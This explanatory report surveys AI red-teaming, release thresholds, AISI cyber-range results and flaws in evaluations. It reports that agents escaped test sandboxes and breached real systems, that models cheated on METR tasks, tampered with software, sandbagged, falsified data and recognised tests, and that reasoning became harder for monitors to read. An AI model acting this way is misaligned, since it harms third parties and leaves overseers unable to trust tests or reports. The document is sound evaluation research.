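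Attack attempts are easy to count, but a large count can mislead. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, discussed a case in which 6,000 attempts to hijack one AI assistant had all failed. By the rule of three, that would put the success rate below 0.05% for further attempts of the same kind. Willison still advised against using such an assistant where a hijacking could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed.

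Testers cannot easily tell when they have searched enough. If successful attacks become rarer as attempts accumulate, few faults may be left to find. In the second Gray Swan competition, the number of successful attacks kept rising in proportion to the number of attempts for every model. Many faults may have remained, or attackers may have kept rewording attacks that had already worked, since Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates.

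The access testers have can bias a result in either direction. Dziemian and colleagues let attackers see the whole conversation up to the planted text and told them exactly which action to cause. A real attacker would seldom know this much, so the researchers regard their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. They did not test attackers who adapt over several turns. In other tests, testers may have only the public interface, or developers may give them a version without safeguards. If that version also refuses to help, the safeguards have not been tested. If it helps and the version with safeguards refuses, testers can see what the safeguards add. CSET recommends always including both versions.

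### Practices too different to compare

Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises by AI companies and at DEF CON, a hacker conference, and found that they had little in common. Some tested for a specific danger, such as risks to national security, while others looked for anything harmful. The attackers were specialists, members of the public or other models. Some teams worked for one round and others for several. People with little time tended to return to subjects where the model was easy to break, leaving harder ones untested. Only three of the six led to public examples of harmful behaviour, and only Anthropic released its full set of attacks.

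They had no objection to developers using red-teaming to find faults, but they complained that the 2023 executive order and many companies offered it as an answer to every safety concern without specifying what it involved, which they thought came close to "security theater". That criticism still applies when a company says only that it has red-teamed its model, which could mean 80 people looking for data leaks or 700,000 hours of computing.

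Feffer and colleagues proposed questions for organisers of red-teaming exercises to answer. Those to answer beforehand include which version of the model they will test and what level of risk they would accept. Afterwards, organisers should report how much time and money they spent, who can see the findings, and who must fix the faults. CSET wants a standards body to publish good practice for common cases. Both proposals would let outsiders judge how much weight to give an exercise that finds no faults.

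*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) advises teams first to decide what counts as a violation, and then to score the request separately from the reply. Most people who ask for help with computer security are defenders, so a model that refuses a legitimate request has also failed. On the same 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse, the leading model with freely downloadable weights produced a violation 44% of the time, while the two best closed models did so less than 1% of the time. A shared set of prompts makes this comparison possible, but it soon becomes outdated as attackers find new methods.

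Repeated competitions and *bounties* (payments for each reported fault) keep the attacks current. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan's competition on planted instructions ran again several times in 2026, and several developers have sponsored a three-week bounty for attacks on agents in real products. Prizes attract skilled attackers, who mostly work on whatever the organisers pay for.

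Disclosure remains the hardest part to fix, because companies have reasons to keep the results private. Gray Swan (2026) now publishes safety results for leading models from tests it pays for itself. It also has a public policy on conflicts of interest, which matters because it sells private tests to AI companies. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that four outside organisations would examine its models and internal systems. One of them, Apollo Research, may publish its own conclusions, and OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable. But Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI can limit which supporting evidence Apollo makes public, so readers may be unable to check its conclusions.

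## Evaluations as conditions for releasing a model

Red-teaming looks for anything that goes wrong. A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do one particular thing that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network or helping someone make a biological weapon, so a high score is a warning.

Because the question is so specific, a developer can decide in advance what to do about the answer. The developer names the capability, sets a threshold, and tests each new model. If a model crosses the threshold, the developer promises not to release it until certain safeguards are in place.

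### From a research paper to company policies

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out a plan for using evaluations in deciding whether to release a model. Its authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres. The paper covered harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and listed nine dangerous capabilities a model might have, including cyber-attack, deception, acquiring weapons and copying itself to other computers.

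Shevlane and colleagues proposed two kinds of test. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, and alignment evaluations measure whether it is inclined to do harm. They expected the second kind to be harder to build. A model's statement that it does not object to being shut down, for example, is little evidence of what it would do given a real chance to prevent it. They therefore suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues the wrong goals. A developer can apply this rule without predicting the model's behaviour. Possible responses include delaying training, training a weaker model, restricting the release or cancelling it.

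Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the British research centre GovAI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed.

| Developer | Policy | First version | What crossing a threshold required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | a higher standard of safeguards before release (until 2026) |
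| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | late 2023 | at "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | measures to reduce the risk, planned in advance |

Before 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set strict conditions for releasing a model. Anthropic could release a model if its capabilities were far enough below the policy's thresholds, or if the model had crossed a threshold and the required safeguards were in place. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place immediately, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

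OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the company more room for judgement. OpenAI may release a model at the High level once safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm, and a group of its own leaders recommends which safeguards are enough. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement as the areas with established thresholds.

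Other companies copied the idea unevenly. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares twelve policies. Eight give conditions for halting development, and only seven address *elicitation*, the work of drawing out a model's full ability during a test. Without thorough elicitation, a test can underestimate a model's abilities and allow a release that should have been blocked. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which had existed for many months before researchers found that asking it to reason step by step greatly improved its answers.

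### A 32-step attack, from task to inference

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs some of the best-documented evaluations. It gets access to many models before release, but it is a research organisation inside a government department, and the developer decides what to do with the results. One of its tests, called The Last Ones, is a *cyber range*, a simulated network built for practising attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how it works:

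1. **Task.** The model starts with access to a small company's network and has to take it over completely. The attack takes 32 steps, beginning with finding out which machines are there.
2. **Human baseline.** AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours.
3. **Attempts.** Each leading model gets ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens for each.
4. **Score.** AISI counts the steps completed and the attempts that reach the end.

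In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results in May for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The last column below gives the 95% confidence interval for each success rate.

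| Model | Complete attacks in 10 attempts | Compatible success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0% to 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 0.3% to 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | 26% to 88% |

Ten attempts are too few to rank most of these models. They are also too few to show that a model lacks the capability, because a model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time. A single success does show that the model has the capability, and an attacker can try more than once.

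AISI inferred that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once given access. It claimed no more than that because the test range had no human defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The newer version of Mythos Preview also shows that a test result applies only to the version tested. AISI noted that capabilities can jump between versions without a new release, so a developer who tests an early version may underestimate the one that ships.

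Models are quickly becoming too capable for the existing tests, and a test that every new model passes can't show which ones have crossed a higher threshold. AISI also has a set of shorter cyber tasks, and in February 2026 it estimated that the length of task a model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. By May, Mythos Preview was completing all six of the longest tasks, which take an expert more than eight hours, on every attempt.

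### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI had been preparing for the High threshold since late 2025. Its models' scores on *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text, had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that the company decided to plan as if every new model could reach High.

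The Critical threshold came up eight months later. As OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities* summarises it, a model is Critical if it can independently develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or carry out a whole attack on a hard target given only a high-level goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for a coming model, Astra. It later confirmed that Astra was Critical.

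OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI can release a model with a Critical rating, but it must reduce the risk sufficiently, both in development and afterwards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For the remaining 8.5%, OpenAI has to rely on other safeguards, such as monitoring and stricter limits on accounts it considers risky.

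The evidence for the rating was mixed at the time. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the outside security company Irregular, found that Astra consistently discovered and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Astra was also hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection (52% compared with 51%). OpenAI's decision to act before the question was settled looks sensible given what AISI found next.

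AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with no planted weaknesses. The models started without login credentials and had to obtain the administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the company's research systems. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November and also rated Critical, succeeded in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence.

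AISI concluded that the results support the Critical rating for both models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the reservations. Some argue for a lower estimate of the danger:

- A mistake in the set-up let the models reach protected internal services from the start.
- The range had automatic protection but no people responding to alarms.
- AISI had turned off one of Windows' defences, which did not work well in the simulation.

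The results may understate what the models can do, since a larger budget, better supporting software or a human partner could all improve them. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, which is the right choice for measuring capability but doesn't show how much an ordinary user could get out of the models. The deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

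OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the model between these two, in October but shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters reported this in September, citing the Wall Street Journal. A threshold for hacking skill does not measure whether a model stays within its authorised scope.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In October 2024 Anthropic still described its policy as a commitment not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that structure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now includes a roadmap of planned safety work, regular *risk reports*, outside review of those reports and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over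 a competitor.

According to AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy*, Anthropic's stated reason was that two years of experience had shown how hard it is to tell when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. The difficulty is real, but it does not by itself justify a weaker promise. OpenAI faced the same uncertainty over Astra and treated "cannot rule out" as a reason to act. The appendix on competitors suggests that Anthropic was also concerned that a company that stops alone may fall behind.

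Outside opinion was divided. GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. It welcomed the new reports, although they rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose, but feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse. TheZvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that people had made important decisions based on promises that the new version broke.

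### Tests that reached real systems

Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that a badly managed test of whether a model can spread itself could result in the model actually spreading. In the summer of 2026, several tests of hacking skill ended in real attacks.

In July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

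*Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that models from both companies attacked real people and organisations during AISI's own tests. AISI had given the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs they used it against real systems. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had tightened internet access, set up live monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most work could resume. The Zero Energy runs took place without internet access.

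These incidents exposed a weakness in safety checks that apply only at release. The model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, and the damage happened while people were still finding out what it could do. OpenAI responded by pausing its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) commits the company to strengthening monitoring and containment at every stage of training. The company is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

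### The case for gates and the case against

Defenders can point out that these evaluations can be done with existing tools. Nobody can prove that a large language model is harmless, but AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days in November, before the launch. Outsiders can also compare models that attempt the same range, which the red-teaming exercises in the previous section seldom allow. And release conditions can lead a developer to act before a model reaches the public. OpenAI's own evaluations and expert assessments led it to treat Astra as possibly Critical in August, and it strengthened the safeguards before the release in September, although the breach at Hugging Face had also prompted some of the changes.

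The critics' first complaint is that developers write the thresholds, judge the results and can change the rules. Anthropic made smaller changes before the one in 2026. According to its list of revisions, in May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on Google's policy, welcomes the lower warning levels added in April 2026 but finds that the framework still depends on internal judgement with "limited external accountability". This seems to me the strongest complaint, because the pressure to move a threshold is greatest when a valuable model is about to cross it.

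The second complaint is that these tests measure what a model can do, and people also need to know what it will do. A capability threshold would not capture the results of two tests of GPT-6 Astra's conduct, in which it did better than GPT-5.6 Sol once and worse once. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, in one simulation, graders raised 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. In another, run by AISI with OpenAI's cyber filters off, Astra tampered with simulated software that other people depend on, without being asked to. It did so in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for Sol, according to The Next Web.

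Gates also apply only to the companies that adopt them. After Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in testing, Moonshot released the model's weights for anyone to download, and whoever runs a downloaded model can remove its safeguards. A gate on the leading closed models therefore delays the point at which similar capabilities become available without safeguards, and AISI's measurements suggest that this delay is getting shorter. In 2025 AISI found open models 6 to 10 months behind the leaders, and it has since measured narrower gaps.

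### What the law requires

Laws have begun to require parts of these policies. The laws differ in whether a developer must test a model, document what it did, or let an outsider check.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations falls into this category. Developers of these models must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. All developers of general-purpose models, with some exceptions for open ones, must keep technical documentation. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Act does not require a routine outside audit, though the Commission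 can evaluate a model itself. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show compliance, calls for independent evaluators in most cases.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, mainly requires documentation. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. Before releasing a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, though it does not have to use any. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

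The developer still chooses the thresholds. If it weakens its framework, California requires it to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, and it then has to follow the weaker version. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, likewise relies on published frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

Outside audits have so far depended mostly on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI's agreement in November to let four outside organisations examine its models is also voluntary. After the Zero Energy results, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest'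 UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hoped for a global agreement and would put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027.

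## When test results mislead

A release threshold helps only if developers correctly interpret the score they compare with it. A low score on a test of hacking skill may come from a faulty test, the rule for counting successes, or a tester who did not get the model to do its best. The model may also have recognised the test and acted differently. All four problems have affected tests of leading models since 2025, and in several cases the size of the effect has been measured.

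### Broken and leaked questions

SWE-bench, published in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Each problem is a fault reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the repair, and its new code must pass tests it cannot see. Some of those tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI worked with engineers to review 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

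By early 2026, the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Many tests rejected correct fixes, including one that required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned.

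Those 82 problems make up about 16% of the set, so a model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%. The leading models were already close to that limit, which had little to do with their skill. Leaked answers could push a model above it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. When OpenAI used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three reproduced the text of some problems or the exact repair. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's identification number. The models had therefore seen some of the problems in training, though the audit does not show how many points this added to their scores.

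OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and within eight months the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported an audit of this test too. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the whole set), while a panel of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

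If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some are easy to pass because their tests check only part of the requested feature. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The errors therefore push scores both up and down, and nobody knows the net effect. The direction matters in a test for a dangerous skill, because a leaked answer can cause a false alarm, while an unfair test can make a capable model look harmless.

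### What counts as a success

METR (2026) had trouble with the scoring rule in June when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it found hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

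| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | outside the range the test can measure |

The rule for counting cheating can change a model's measured time horizon, the task length at which its success rate is 50%. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, solves it honestly three times, cheats four times and fails three times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% (three out of six) if the tester discards the attempts where it cheated, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The task is therefore beyond the model's time horizon under the first rule, exactly at it under the second, and within it under the third.

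None of the rules is right for every purpose. Counting a cheat as a failure suits someone who wants to know how much honest work the model will do, but the model might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Counting it as a success credits the model with solutions it never produced. Discarding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust, and believes the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often a model cheats.

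METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI progress, so the test meant to support the conclusion contributed little to it. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it tells readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

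### Getting the model to do its best

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, calls the model's capability scores a lower bound because better elicitation could raise them. Nobody knows a model's true maximum, so nobody can measure the whole shortfall, but a tester can sometimes measure the part that has a known cause.

Refusals can also make test results misleading. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) reports a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical laboratory knowledge that someone making a biological weapon would need. Experts set the warning level at 80%. Astra scored below it, with 38 correct answers (63.3%), but it refused or sidestepped many questions, and counting all of those as correct raises its score to 90%. Its real ability lies somewhere between the two scores, and OpenAI used the higher one.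 Safety training, which protects the public, caused the refusals and so made the model harder to test.

Testers can keep refusals from hiding what a model can do if the developer gives them a version that refuses less. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, received two ordinary versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and one called "railfree", all with the biology filters switched off. The best of the three scored 68.3% on one expert-level test, compared with 59.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's summary gives only the best result, so it does not show how much the refusals had been hiding.

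Testers may also get only a few days with a model that users and attackers will have for months. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, had three days with Astra. AISI could not finish its tests of how easily a monitor can follow Astra's work as an agent.

### A model that recognises the test

A test of a car's brakes has to reproduce road conditions, such as the car's weight, its speed and the heat of the discs. If the match is close, the brakes will work on the road as they did in the test, because brakes cannot detect a test. The Volkswagen diesel cars that caused a scandal in 2015 detected emissions tests only because engineers had programmed them to. A language model can learn to tell a test from real use without anyone intending it, an ability called *evaluation awareness*.

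A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test breaks the condition that test examples and real ones come from the same source. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real cases, recognises 95% of tests, and never misbehaves in a test it recognises. It has about a 61% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row, and the tester would then use the rule of three to put the failure rate below 0.3%. More tests of the same kind would not help, because the measured rate would settle at 0.05%, a twentieth of the true one.

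In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming* (September 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a written set of rules against scheming before acting. OpenAI reports that covert actions, such as lying or secretly sabotaging work, fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Mentions in the models' reasoning that they might be in a test also became more common, rising from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. In a separate experimental run, OpenAI trained a model only for capability, and the rate rose from 2% to 20.6%.

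To find out whether awareness changed behaviour, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning, removing remarks such as "This might be an alignment test" from some runs and inserting them into others. Covert actions were rarer when the remark was present. Because the researchers made the change themselves, this is causal evidence, not just a correlation. They concluded that awareness probably accounts for part of the improvement. That part may be fairly small, since the remarks became more common by only about 2 percentage points in o3, while covert actions fell by more than 12. However, a model could also recognise a test without writing it down. Apollo Research now holds that any training against scheming has to work even when models can tell tests from real use.

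Newer models mention being evaluated much more often. Apollo found that Astra did so in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, the figure for Astra was 50.6%. In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified research data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo judged that Astra's low rate was not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because Astra showed so much awareness of being evaluated and Apollo had so little time.

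Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's simulated hacking tasks, Astra attacked software outside its assignment. It often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and it sometimes spotted real inaccuracies in the simulation. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes are simulated, the tests are weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then acted. AISI could not yet tell how much the belief influenced Astra, and was running further experiments.

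OpenAI uses the broader term *metagaming* for a model's reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it, and says developers can treat a test with a lot of metagaming like one whose questions have leaked. Another model reads the reasoning and judges whether it affected the outcome. OpenAI acknowledges that this judgement does not establish whether the reasoning caused the outcome, which the 2025 editing experiment could do.

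### Underperforming on purpose

A model that recognises a test of dangerous skills could also do badly on purpose, which is called *sandbagging*. In the 2025 study, the version of o4-mini trained against scheming did not sandbag in any of 600 samples of one test. After further training for capability, it sandbagged in 14 of 600. Many of the 14 included reasoning about the test's purpose and how to satisfy its grader, and none mentioned the rules against scheming. The effect was small and the setting artificial, but the model had not been told to pursue any goal, and the safety training had seemed to remove the behaviour.

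Other experiments test whether a model can deliberately underperform when told to. OpenAI told GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and accuracy dropped from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the models to hide what they were doing, a monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's cases but few of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if it tried this. The experiment shows that Astra can underperform when told to, but gives no evidence that it does so unprompted.

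### Tests built from real use

One way to counter evaluation awareness is to make tests look like ordinary work. OpenAI does this by replaying past conversations with a new model, and it found almost no metagaming in GPT-5.6 Sol's replays. The replays' forecasts were also roughly accurate. They predicted that Sol would overstep its instructions more often than GPT-5.5 when OpenAI's own staff used it for work, and monitoring of that work showed an increase of similar size. In replayed ChatGPT conversations, the rate of a given misbehaviour typically differed from the real rate by a factor of 1.5.

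The method worked less well for Astra, whose reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which a mixture of models did. When OpenAI asked a model to pick the real task from pairs of real and replayed versions, it picked the replay 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than Sol in the full set and about 57% fewer when OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed awareness, so awareness that the models wrote down does not explain the improvement.

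Replays cover only what users have already done. To find out what a model would do if it had a chance to steal its own weights, a tester has to invent the scenario, and an invented scenario is easier to recognise as a test.

### Monitoring after release and looking inside

Monitoring a model after release partly avoids the problem, because the model is doing real tasks rather than tests. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's outside work that involves tools. Monitoring can catch harm only once the model has started to act, though, and a model may still behave differently if it expects a monitor. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning but did not ask it to hide anything. The monitor's detection rate fell well below its earlier 100%. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught every case.

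METR took some comfort from Sol's open misbehaviour, because OpenAI's monitoring had found it and OpenAI had reported it, so worse tendencies would probably have come to light too. But METR says it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might only have learned to escape notice. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the system card, likewise argues that some of Astra's better behaviour may be a warning sign. Fewer failures could therefore mean that a model behaves better or that it hides its misbehaviour better, and METR thinks that telling which is true requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

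Some researchers hope to use a model's *activations*, the outputs of its neurons while it runs, to detect what its answers don't show. Classifiers already check GPT-5.6 Sol's activations for sensitive subjects and can stop an answer midway. Detecting deception or awareness of a test is harder than detecting a subject, because people can confidently label examples of a subject. OpenAI lists activations among the alternatives it is still investigating for monitoring misaligned behaviour.

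### Written reasoning becomes less dependable

All the awareness rates above come from a model's *chain of thought*, the working it writes before it answers. OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that described reading the chain of thought as a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. OpenAI avoids penalising bad thoughts in training because a model might learn to stop writing them down.

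In September 2026 OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how much a monitor can learn from Astra's reasoning. Astra writes less and sometimes nothing at all. When OpenAI compared passages of equal length, most of the gap to Sol closed, but in two kinds of test it remained. Other measurements point the same way:

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed an instruction about how to write its reasoning, OpenAI's test | 16.1% | 60.9% |
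| Followed such an instruction, AISI's test | 48% | 93% |
| Length of mathematics problem it solves half the time with no written reasoning, AISI's test | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The first two rows matter because a model that controls its reasoning could keep incriminating thoughts out of it. The third matters because a model that can solve a problem without writing leaves no reasoning to read. AISI cautions that the 30.9 minutes may be too high, since some of the problems may have leaked into Astra's training data. AISI also found that outside users see only summaries of the reasoning, and that up to 80% of those summaries were missing in long simulated hacking tasks.

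The decline has limits. OpenAI asked Astra to solve long mathematics problems secretly while it wrote software, and a monitor with full access always detected it. OpenAI infers that Astra cannot hide long reasoning inside unrelated text, so misbehaviour that needs a lot of thought should still leave traces. *GPT-6 Astra* argues that the evidence does not justify this inference.

Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes another worry. Several safety experts fear that Astra's design, which passes information repeatedly through the same layers, will encourage other companies to build models whose reasoning people cannot read at all. OpenAI is fairly confident that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but it does not know what did. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026) that auditors need methods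 that do not rely only on written reasoning. It has also promised not to accept a further decline past a certain limit without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it gave no figure for the limit.

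## Safety cases: arguments built on the evidence

Developers cannot fully trust either test scores or a model's written reasoning, so they have to combine several imperfect kinds of evidence. Engineers in dangerous industries do this in a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

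A safety case starts from a top claim, such as that a signalling system is safe enough for a particular railway line. Its writers divide the claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence, such as a test report or a calculation. They must also explain why the smaller claims together establish the larger one. A folder of test results lacks this explanation, so a reader cannot tell which results matter or what is missing.

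### From reactors to railways

Britain did much to turn the idea into law. After a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, it began licensing commercial nuclear sites and required operators to justify the safety of their plants to government inspectors. In July 1988 explosions and fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended that the operator of every offshore installation submit a safety case, and regulations followed in 1992. Railway companies came under similar rules in 1994, as the government privatised British Rail.

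An operator can follow every rule and still face a danger the rule-writers didn't foresee. Under a safety-case regime, the operator has to find the dangers of its own plant and argue that it controls them, and the regulator looks for flaws in the argument.

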